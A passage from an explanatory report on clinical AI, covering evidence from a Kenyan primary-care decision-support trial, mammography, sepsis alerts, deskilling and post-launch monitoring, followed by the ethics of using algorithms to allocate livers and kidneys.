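In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that many conditions in primary care get better with little or no treatment. A better decision often makes no measurable difference to these patients. Other benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. If Njeri had missed the boy's heart defect, for example, the trial might well have counted his visit as a success.

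### Notes, treatment plans and prescriptions

AI Consult had a clearer effect on what clinicians wrote. The family physicians graded the records of 2,000 consultations without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 for the completeness of the notes, and 1.71 for the treatment plan.

It is hard to know how much of this reflects better care. The model reviews the written record, and the software lets clinicians copy its suggestions into it, so the notes could improve more than the treatment. The better treatment plans are more encouraging than the fuller notes, because a plan usually determines which drugs and tests the patient gets.

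The researchers also compared some specific decisions and found little difference between the groups. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% of those in the AI Consult group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Clinicians in the two groups were about equally likely to diagnose high blood pressure and malnutrition, and to prescribe malaria drugs incorrectly. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so real differences could have gone undetected.

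Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with AI Consult, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this comparison does not include the full cost of owning and running the system. They also made it after the trial, as one of several, so it needs confirmation.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also gives unusually direct evidence about how clinicians use their power to reject advice. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. They rated the advice, recorded whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified.

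| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was definitely or mostly safe in 92% of cases, but the clinicians fully followed it in fewer than one case in five. The experts thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified.

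In at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, a clinician did not fully follow good advice and the experts thought this was unjustified. That is how many cases would remain if the 716 unjustified decisions included all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 cases in which the experts rated the advice neutral, unsafe or inappropriate. By contrast, the clinicians had at most 42 chances to protect a patient by rejecting unsafe or inappropriate advice.

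The pop-up could make clinicians acknowledge an alert but not act on it. Their most common mistake was ignoring correct advice, the opposite of automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated advice. Giving clinicians the final say was meant as a safeguard, but it had a serious downside in these cases.

There are several reasons not to conclude that the software should have made the decisions. Clinicians who followed only part of the advice may have followed the most important part. Some may have had good reasons they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test. Advice can also be safe but not worth acting on. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

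The count also gives every case equal weight, although one dangerous prescription could do more harm than many incomplete histories. Rare errors add up, too, because Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. By the end of an earlier study there, about 35% of visits with AI Consult started with a red alert. If 4.2% of those alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, somebody would have to catch about 15 such recommendations a day.

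The review also covered only cases with a red alert, so it cannot show how often AI Consult gave a green tick to a serious mistake, or whether clinicians checked their own work less carefully when they saw a green tick.

### The earlier study at the same clinics

The earlier study, by Korom and colleagues, covered 39,849 patient visits with 106 clinicians at 15 Penda clinics, and compared clinicians who had access to AI Consult with those who did not. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Penda developed AI Consult with its software supplier, using a model made by OpenAI. The researchers work for Penda, OpenAI or the local government. The later trial was more independent, although two of its researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

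The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits and treatment errors in roughly 55%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors the reviewers counted evidently do not lead to a failure within two weeks, so a tool can prevent many errors but few failures.

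Patients' own reports were consistent across the studies. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Korom and colleagues also had LLMs grade the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% by GPT-4.1's grading and 13% by the physicians'. A hospital that uses one model to evaluate another's advice may therefore get too favourable a result, perhaps because both models respond to the same things in a record.

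The tool's effect also depended on how Penda introduced it. An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff found many cases where clinicians had ignored correct advice. The newer version runs automatically, and its effect grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement, which may have weakened the effect but gives a better idea of what happens when a clinic simply switches the software on.

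### Breast screening

Trials of breast screening have produced stronger evidence of benefit, but in these programmes AI usually does more than advise. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to *Screening performance and characteristics*, the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

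The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, unlike in deferral systems that leave some entirely to a model. Because the AI both allocated the readings and marked the images, the trial cannot show how much each function contributed to the benefit.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. These are often cancers that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly.

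The rate of interval cancer was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 and 93 cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily arise by chance. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and found that it was.

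*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of the generally more aggressive types. These figures are less certain than the overall result because they come from subsets of an already small number of cancers.

The extra cancers found at screening greatly outnumber the interval cancers it may have prevented, because screening detects several times as many cancers as appear between rounds. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up would help separate these two groups. MASAI already shows that a hospital can save a large share of radiologists' reading time without an evident increase in missed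 cancers.

The PRAIM study in Germany tested a similar idea on a larger scale but without random assignment. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose whether to use AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the model had rated it highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while the share of women recalled for further tests was about the same.

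Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, they may have used it for different kinds of mammogram, or read more carefully when they used it. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but only random assignment deals with unmeasured ones. PRAIM adds to the evidence that screening programmes can use such software under ordinary conditions, but MASAI is better evidence that the AI caused the improvement.

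The safety net had an advantage over AI Consult because its alerts were more specific. It interrupted radiologists only after they had reached a conclusion, and only when the model strongly disagreed, so each alert pointed to a specific disagreement about a specific image. A clinician who receives a red alert from AI Consult about an incomplete history has a less clear-cut question to answer and may have many patients waiting.

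### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts on a large scale without first testing them in randomised trials. One of the most widely used, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes from the company that supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an external validation (a test on patients not used to develop the model) that found it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Cognizant adds that the model did not go through FDA clearance because it counted as decision support, which left each hospital to oversee it.

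At a sensitivity of 33%, the alert in the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients would flag only about 17 of the 50 with sepsis and miss about 33. Doctors and nurses might still recognise many of those 33 without the alert, so a sensitivity of 33% does not mean that two thirds of patients with sepsis went untreated.

A model can perform worse at a new hospital because its patients differ, or because its staff order laboratory tests at different times or record infections differently. Some models also learn from signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for blood cultures. The alert may then be correct but come too late to be useful. A hospital would need to check how many patients the alert identified before the staff did, which sensitivity alone does not measure.

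Other sepsis alerts have had more encouraging results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five American hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among those whose clinician did not.

This comparison is between quick and slow responses to the same alert, so it does not directly show what would have happened without the alert. Clinicians may respond faster when the signs of infection are clear, the ward has enough staff, or the patient is otherwise likely to do well. Each of these could lower the death rate even if the alert had no effect. The result is consistent with the alert saving lives when clinicians act on it promptly.

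Results from other systems are also encouraging. Of eight sepsis prediction systems in use at more than 40 hospitals, five had mortality results. Deaths fell in all five, but the fall was statistically significant in only two. Hospitals also tend to introduce an alert as part of a wider effort to treat sepsis faster, and those that see deaths fall have more reason to publish. A fairer test would be to switch the alert on at randomly chosen wards or hospitals first.

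### Deskilling

A system can improve decisions while it is in use and still weaken the clinician's ability to work without it. TechTarget's *Survey* summarises a March 2026 survey of 355 American doctors and nurses, in which 74% expected this loss of skill, known as deskilling, to be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. That figure does not measure how many clinicians have lost skills.

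The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected adenomas on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system. They looked only at procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

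If AI caused the fall, it is large enough to matter, because doctors would find adenomas in six fewer of every 100 patients. But a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier and spent less time on each examination.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have had the skill to recognise an adenoma, since three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget it. They may have come to rely on the markings and searched less thoroughly without them. A reminder or a few unaided sessions might reverse that habit, but lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

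A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work unaided. It would record how long each doctor spent searching for adenomas and run long enough to show whether any loss was temporary. If the doctors from the AI group searched for as long as the others but found fewer adenomas, that would be evidence of lost skill.

Clinicians may instead learn from some tools. In the first Kenyan study, the share of AI Consult visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. Part of the fall may reflect better record-keeping, since a missing vital sign, such as pulse, could trigger an alert. The clinicians also still had the tool, so the study does not show what they would have done without it. They might have slipped back,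 as doctors did when they stopped getting feedback from the Leeds program for abdominal pain.

The difference may lie in when the tool steps in. AI Consult comments on a decision that the clinician has already written down, while a colonoscopy system marks an adenoma before the doctor has had to find it. Clinicians seem more likely to build skill if they decide first and then hear about their mistakes, but nobody has tested the two designs against each other. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into which design choices help clinicians to improve and which encourage them to stop thinking for themselves.

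How much deskilling matters also depends on how often clinicians have to rely on their own skills. A hospital could accept some loss of skill if the AI were always available and doctors using it did better than they had before. It would need to be more careful if the software often failed, if doctors also worked at clinics without it, or if the hospital relied on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. In the last case, doctors would become less able to catch those mistakes the longer the hospital used the AI.

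### Monitoring after launch

The performance of a system can change after a hospital starts using it, which is known as drift. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists lists software updates, changes in the patient population, and differences in scanners and imaging methods among the causes. Drift can be hard for an individual clinician to notice, because a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% means one more missed case among every ten patients with the disease, and the missed cases are spread over many shifts and doctors.

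It is unclear how many hospitals monitor these systems after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This does not support Yesil's conclusion that no such monitoring took place, because a team may monitor a system without mentioning it in a paper about how they built it. Yesil also does not name the review, so readers cannot check how it selected studies or defined formal oversight.

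Other reviews are more cautious. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that oversight after launch exists, but that the literature does not fully specify it and contains little evidence from systems in routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that the strongest evidence comes from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and in technically advanced fields such as radiology. In the survey that TechTarget describes, only 27% of clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. About a third of those who knew of a policy said it included guidelines for checking the accuracy of the output.

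Part of the problem is deciding who should validate, monitor and correct a system. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, includes the Epic Sepsis Model among several cases in which nobody had clearly assigned this work or consistently carried it out. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that each system have a named clinical owner, with a wider hospital committee to oversee it. The supplier may provide updates and documentation, but the hospital would decide whether to keep using the system and record which version was running. A new scanner, a change in the patient population or a software update would trigger a new check.

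Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) reports that a British national commission recommended in September 2026 that regulators monitor AI systems for as long as they are in use, instead of relying on a single approval. The government backed all of the commission's recommendations.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals track alerts, overrides, false positives, further tests and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and examine the results for different groups of patients. It also recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version.

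Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rising rate could mean that the model is getting worse, that clinicians are tired of alerts, or that they have become better at spotting its errors. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians rejected 23% of red alerts outright and only partly followed another 57%. A manager who saw only those figures might have thought the advice was poor, but the experts who reviewed it found most of it sound. A low rate may mean only that clinicians are accepting everything without reading it.

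To tell these possibilities apart, somebody has to judge both the advice and the decision in a sample of cases. The sample should include patients for whom the system raised no alert, because override records don't include the cases it missed. It also has to be large enough to detect rare unsafe advice. Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In the later trial, 1.1% of red alerts fell into the worst category. If that share of recommendations were unsafe, an audit of 100 cases would find none about a third of the time.

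Penda's experience also shows how much the burden of alerts depends on details that an accuracy figure does not capture. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished writing. The model also raised too many alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The developers changed the trigger to stop the repeated pop-ups, and relaxed the standard for histories because clinicians would have had to change their record-keeping too much to meet it. Both changes affected which mistakes the tool would catch, so making them required clinical knowledge.

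Successful treatment can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of death under their current care, and doctors respond to its alerts with treatment that halves the risk. About 15 patients die instead of 30, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the developers then retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will underestimate the risk for similar patients and may stop raising the alerts that prompted treatment. The monitoring team therefore needs to know what clinicians did after each alert as well as what happened to the patient.

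## Why is it hard to automate the choice of who gets scarce care?

A donor liver given to one patient is no longer available to the others who need it, whereas treating a patient after a sepsis alert rarely takes treatment away from anyone else. Software that ranks patients for a liver therefore needs a rule for comparing their claims, and accurate predictions do not determine what that rule should be.

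### Three patients and one liver

Suppose that one liver is available for three patients, and that a model predicts perfectly how many years each will live.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 10 |

Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, distinguish three grounds for priority. Urgency is how soon a patient will die without a transplant, and it favours A, who has about ten weeks. Utility is how long a patient will live with one, and it favours B. Benefit is the difference the transplant makes, and it favours C. These grounds favour different patients even when the model's predictions are correct, so a better model would not settle who should get the transplant.

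There is a serious case for each ground. Choosing by benefit produces the most life in total, since the three patients live 17.2 years between them if C gets the liver, 15.2 if B does and 11 if A does. Choosing by utility makes the organ last, so fewer people need a second one. Choosing by urgency gives the liver to A, who cannot wait. If another suitable liver arrives in six months, giving the first to A and the second to C means all three are alive two years from now. Giving the first to C and the second to B would add more years in total, but A would die within weeks.

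Some people defend waiting time as a ground for choosing, because nobody then loses a place to a later arrival. But it favours those whose doctors put them on the list early, and *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, notes that patients and doctors can easily influence it. Others would favour the young because they have had less life, even when an older patient would gain as many years. Still others think everyone on the list has an equal claim to live, and so should have an equal chance in a lottery. A lottery among A, B and C would add 7.3 years on average instead of the 10 that C would gain, which its defenders would accept in order to treat the three as equals.

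Opinion on who should get a liver depends partly on who is asked. *Benefit in liver transplantation* (Englschalk, Eser and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey that asked 502 people in Germany to weigh urgency against the prospect of success. Medical staff, medical students and people outside medicine tended to favour the prospect of success. Patients who had received a liver or were waiting for one more often chose urgency or an equal balance. The researchers interpreted the answers as views about benefit, but their question asked about the patient who would live longest with the new liver, which is the measure this report calls utility. The survey therefore cannot show how many respondents would still choose B over C after learning that B could live for six years without the liver.

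American policy also applies different principles to different organs, so a developer has no single American view of fair allocation to program. According to the review, the liver score ranks patients by urgency, the kidney system directs the best kidneys to patients likely to live longest, and the lung score combines urgency with survival after the transplant. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since dialysis can keep a patient with kidney failure alive for years and no machine can do the same for a patient with liver failure.

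### Stating the values from the top down

One way to program the choice is to write down the values and their weights. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) calls this the top-down approach. The United States has begun to adopt organ allocation rules of this kind, which give each factor a published weight and rank patients by their total score.

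Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues give the example of a rule that weights urgency at 70% and predicted survival at 30%. A transplant committee trying to follow this rule might give survival too much weight without noticing, while a program would apply the same weights every time. But the weights mean little until somebody decides how to measure each factor.

Suppose the designers measure urgency by the years a patient has left without a transplant, and scale the results so that the most urgent patient gets 1 and the least urgent gets 0. A then gets 1, C gets 0.86 and B gets 0. Scaling survival with a transplant in the same way gives B 1, C 0.7 and A 0. Alternatively, the designers could measure urgency by whether the patient will die within three months, which gives A 1 and the others 0. The totals, with the same 70% and 30% weights, are:

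| Measure of urgency | A | B | C | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.81 | C |
| Death within three months | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | A |

Both versions follow the published weights, but they give the liver to different people. In a public debate about the percentages, people could overlook the technical choice that determines who gets it.

The larger difficulty is agreeing on the values at all. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) points out that ethicists support many moral theories, and that these are often too vague to program and conflict in real cases. Top-down rules can also be too rigid for decisions that depend on many personal details, such as when to end life support. They are better suited to organ allocation, because urgency and survival are easier to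 quantify and transplant authorities already publish their criteria.

### Learning the values from the bottom up

The alternative is to let a model infer the values from examples, such as the past decisions of transplant committees. Nobody then has to agree on explicit weights, and two patients with identical records get the same answer. Training on many committees' decisions can also dilute any one committee's peculiarities. But the model will reproduce any bias the committees shared, and it offers no way to improve on past practice. If a health service decides that a neglected group should have better access to transplants, somebody has to write that into the system explicitly.

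The examples can also come from asking people what they think is right. Freedman and colleagues tried this for kidney exchanges, which serve patients who each have a willing donor whose kidney does not suit them. Two pairs can swap if each patient's donor suits the other patient. With many pairs, there are too many possible combinations to search by hand, so exchanges use algorithms.

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider. They kept age, health-related behaviour and general health, the three that most people thought it should consider. From these they made eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get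 a kidney. They preferred the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6%.

A statistical model turned these choices into a score p for each patient, chosen so that the following formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The favourite had a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission had 0.24. The formula predicts that about 81% of people (1/1.24) would choose the first over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that these scores do not make the first patient four times as important to save. A high score reflects how many people agree, which can be nearly everyone even when the reason is weak and little is at stake.

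For this reason, they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the solution with the highest total score from those that reached that number. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, patients with the highest score found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference.

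That last result is reassuring only for tie-breaking. The algorithm never had to choose between two younger patients and three older ones, where the size of the scores would matter. The judgements also came from online workers who had no medical advice, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights for real patients.

Another problem is that people sometimes change their answers to the same case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave participants the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In cases that divided the participants, individuals departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed more often in cases that involved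 more tradeoffs.

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer a system should learn when a participant's earlier and later answers to the same question differ. The later answer is better if the participant has thought more carefully about the question, but it may be worse if the participant is tired. Their analysis suggests that some people came to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to change their answers at random. However, a record of choices does not show which changes a person would endorse.

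Averaging over hundreds of people should remove much of the random variation in their choices. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' choices, not of the group's overall ranking, which may be much steadier. But averaging does not resolve disagreements of principle. If half the public would always put A first and the other half would always put C first, a model fitted to all their choices may produce a compromise that nobody supports.

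The formula may also misrepresent how people think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, someone might care a great deal whether a patient has any children, but not whether the patient has two or three. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. A more flexible model could learn the thresholds, but its designers would need many more answers from each person, and the model would be harder to explain to a patient.

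A hospital could now simply ask an LLM who should get scarce care. In a 2023 blog post about their liver survey, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues report that ChatGPT's answers about allocation were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Later models may be more consistent, but consistency alone would not show whose values the answers reflected or why patients should accept them.

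### Values that nobody announced

Many systems that affect who gets care have no stated ethical rule. Their designers set out to predict something useful, and they introduce values when they choose which outcome to predict, which variables to allow and which data to use.

The best-known example of the first is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper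 cites industry estimates that tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

A model that treats cost as a measure of need can rank patients wrongly even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted both costs exactly would rank the first patient ahead of the second for help. It would do very well when tested against the bills, and predicting costs more accurately would not help the second patient.

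Predicting illness instead of cost is better, but a health system that does so is still choosing need over benefit, because the sickest patients may not be the ones who would benefit most from extra help. That may well be the right choice, but it is the same kind of choice as the one between A and C.

The period over which a model counts survival matters as much. The review of American organ allocation reports that the lung score considered survival only up to one year after a transplant. Under that limit, all three patients live for the full year with a new liver, and B and C do so even without one. A gains 0.8 years and the others gain nothing, so a ranking by benefit puts A first instead of C.

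Designers also have to choose which variables to include, and some are contentious. The original version of the Kidney Donor Risk Index, which estimates how likely a donated kidney is to fail, treated a kidney from a Black donor as having about a 20% higher rate of failure than an otherwise identical kidney from another donor. The review found no established biological reason for this, and reports that including race led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. One of the studies it covers removed race from the index and tested the result on nearly 67,000 transplants. The study measured accuracy with the c-statistic, which is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order (a coin toss would score 0.5). It fell only from 0.640 to 0.639, so including race had added almost nothing to the index's accuracy.

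However, removing a variable does not always make a system fair. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that the remaining data often carry the effects of past discrimination. Including a variable can also correct an injustice. For example, a recent American liver score added points for women because a blood test had understated how ill they were.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many plans for rationing ventilators relied partly on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), although intensive care doctors had developed it in the 1990s for a different purpose, to describe how ill patients with sepsis were. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), with more points for worse function. The score doesn't determine which patients should get priority. A rule that put the sickest first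 would favor patients with high scores, but the rationing plans generally favored those with low scores because they seemed more likely to survive.

The kidney points depend largely on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A patient with long-standing kidney disease may have 3 of these points before catching the virus, and 3 more for the lungs bring the total to 6. Another patient with 4 points for the lungs and 1 for clotting has a total of 5 and comes first, despite having worse lungs. The score gives chronic kidney disease the same points as sudden kidney failure. That might be justified if both reduce the chance of surviving on a ventilator by the same amount, but the score includes no test of this. Kidney failure is also more common among Black Americans, so this scoring affects them more.

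The data can also reflect hidden choices about who gets care. Records of transplant patients include only people whom a doctor referred and a hospital accepted. A model trained on these records may rank those patients well but leave out people who never reached the list, and measuring its accuracy on the list will not reveal the omission.

### Whether predicted behaviour should count

Some outcomes depend on what patients do after treatment. A transplant patient who skips anti-rejection drugs or returns to heavy drinking may lose the new organ. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues compare two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver in the first year. One has an immune system that is likely to attack it, and the other is likely to skip the drugs. They argue that if allocation takes account of the first patient's risk, it should also take account of the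 second's, because the liver is equally likely to fail and another patient would have gained more from it.

One objection is that this punishes people for things they have not done. Someone who loses priority because of a prediction may die before they can prove it wrong. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues accept that it is hard to hold patients responsible for future behaviour, but reply that the policy can be justified without blaming anyone. The patient with the troublesome immune system has done nothing wrong either, and still gets lower priority so that the liver does more good.

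That reply is persuasive only if the predictions are good enough. They cite a preliminary model of harmful drinking after a liver transplant with an AUC of 0.692. (The AUC, like the c-statistic, is the share of pairs ranked correctly.) They compare this with about 0.7 for the urgency score that many countries use for livers, and conclude that behaviour need not be harder to predict than biology. But the American review reports 0.862 and 0.869 for recent versions of that score when predicting death within 90 days, so the drinking model is much weaker by that standard. The drinking model's positive predictive value was 0.82, meaning that nearly one in five of the patients it flagged would not have gone on to drink harmfully.

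Behavioural predictions may also disadvantage poorer patients or some ethnic groups, who can find it harder to maintain steady treatment. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues respond that biological predictions can do this too, since the risk of rejection may vary with ancestry. They recommend leaving out predictors that are closely tied to such groups and monitoring the results. They also show that it is difficult to exclude behaviour altogether. The British liver score includes hepatitis C, which affects survival directly but is also associated with injecting drugs and drinking. A committee could be penalising predicted drug use through this variable without ever having agreed to do so.

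The two patients also differ in how much a hospital can help them. It can often help someone take their tablets, with simpler doses, reminders or treatment for addiction, but it may have fewer ways to change how an immune system responds. A prediction of poor adherence is therefore a reason to offer help before considering a lower priority. A model that learned from patients who received little help will overestimate the risk for those who get more.

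### What the British public said

Both papers by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues take their evidence on British opinion from one online survey of 172 adults, conducted in 2022. To test views on behaviour, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read about one of two patients with a high risk of rejection. Lower priority was acceptable to 91.9% of those who read that the patient's immune system caused the risk, and to 69.8% of those who read that the patient was predicted to be less likely to take the drugs.

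The wording may have raised the second figure. Participants read that the AI had based its prediction on a genetic test and was right 90% of the time. Real systems are less accurate and would be more likely to use records such as missed appointments, which can reflect a lack of money or transport. People who accept the genetic prediction might object to one based on such records. Participants also did not think that all behaviour was relevant. Given a list of possible factors, 78.6% would have given priority for better predicted adherence, but only 24.7% for a lower risk of future crime and 21.2% for a greater future contribution to society.

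AI was acceptable to 69.2% of respondents in liver allocation, compared with 84.3% in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82.0%) than people, but 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases. They were divided on how to program it, with 40.7% preferring a system that learned from past human decisions and 34.9% preferring one with specific objectives.

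These figures show that people do not reject the idea outright, but not that they prefer AI to a human committee. The researchers did not ask for that comparison because earlier studies had found a general preference for people, and they acknowledge that leaving it out may have made the answers more favourable. Even a minority's objections could have serious effects, because the public supplies the organs. In the survey, 10.5% agreed that AI allocation would make them less likely to donate, while 72.7% disagreed. If even some of that 10.5% withdrew, the loss of organs could outweigh the gain from allocating the rest more efficiently.

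### Leaving the choice to clinicians

If software cannot settle whose claim is strongest, one reason to let doctors decide is that they can see things at the bedside that a score omits. One patient's blood test may be out of date, and another may have a complication that the form has no box for. These facts are like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and a ranking that ignored them would be worse.

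But the choice between A, B and C does not depend on a missing fact. Medical training helps a doctor estimate how long each patient will live, but not decide whether A's ten weeks matter more than C's ten extra years. Freedman and colleagues similarly argue that it is not clear that doctors are especially well placed to judge how much having young children should count. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists preferred to focus on patients' health and leave wider social questions to policymakers.

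Doctors also have a duty to the patient in front of them. A's doctor should argue for A and C's doctor for C, and patients would have reason to worry about a doctor who did otherwise. Ranking patients requires impartiality between people who may be in different hospitals, and no single doctor has met them all. If each doctor is a good advocate, an informal system will favour the patient whose doctor is most persuasive or best connected, but if doctors try to be impartial, each patient loses an advocate.

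Discretion also produces inconsistent decisions. In the kidney cases, people changed their answers most often when they had to weigh several factors at once, as transplant committees do. These people were not doctors, so their rates of change do not measure how often a committee would reverse itself. Two committees may weigh the same factors differently without knowing it, and a patient who is not chosen may never learn which factor mattered. Without a stated reason, the patient has little to appeal against, and an outsider who suspects bias has to infer it from many separate decisions.

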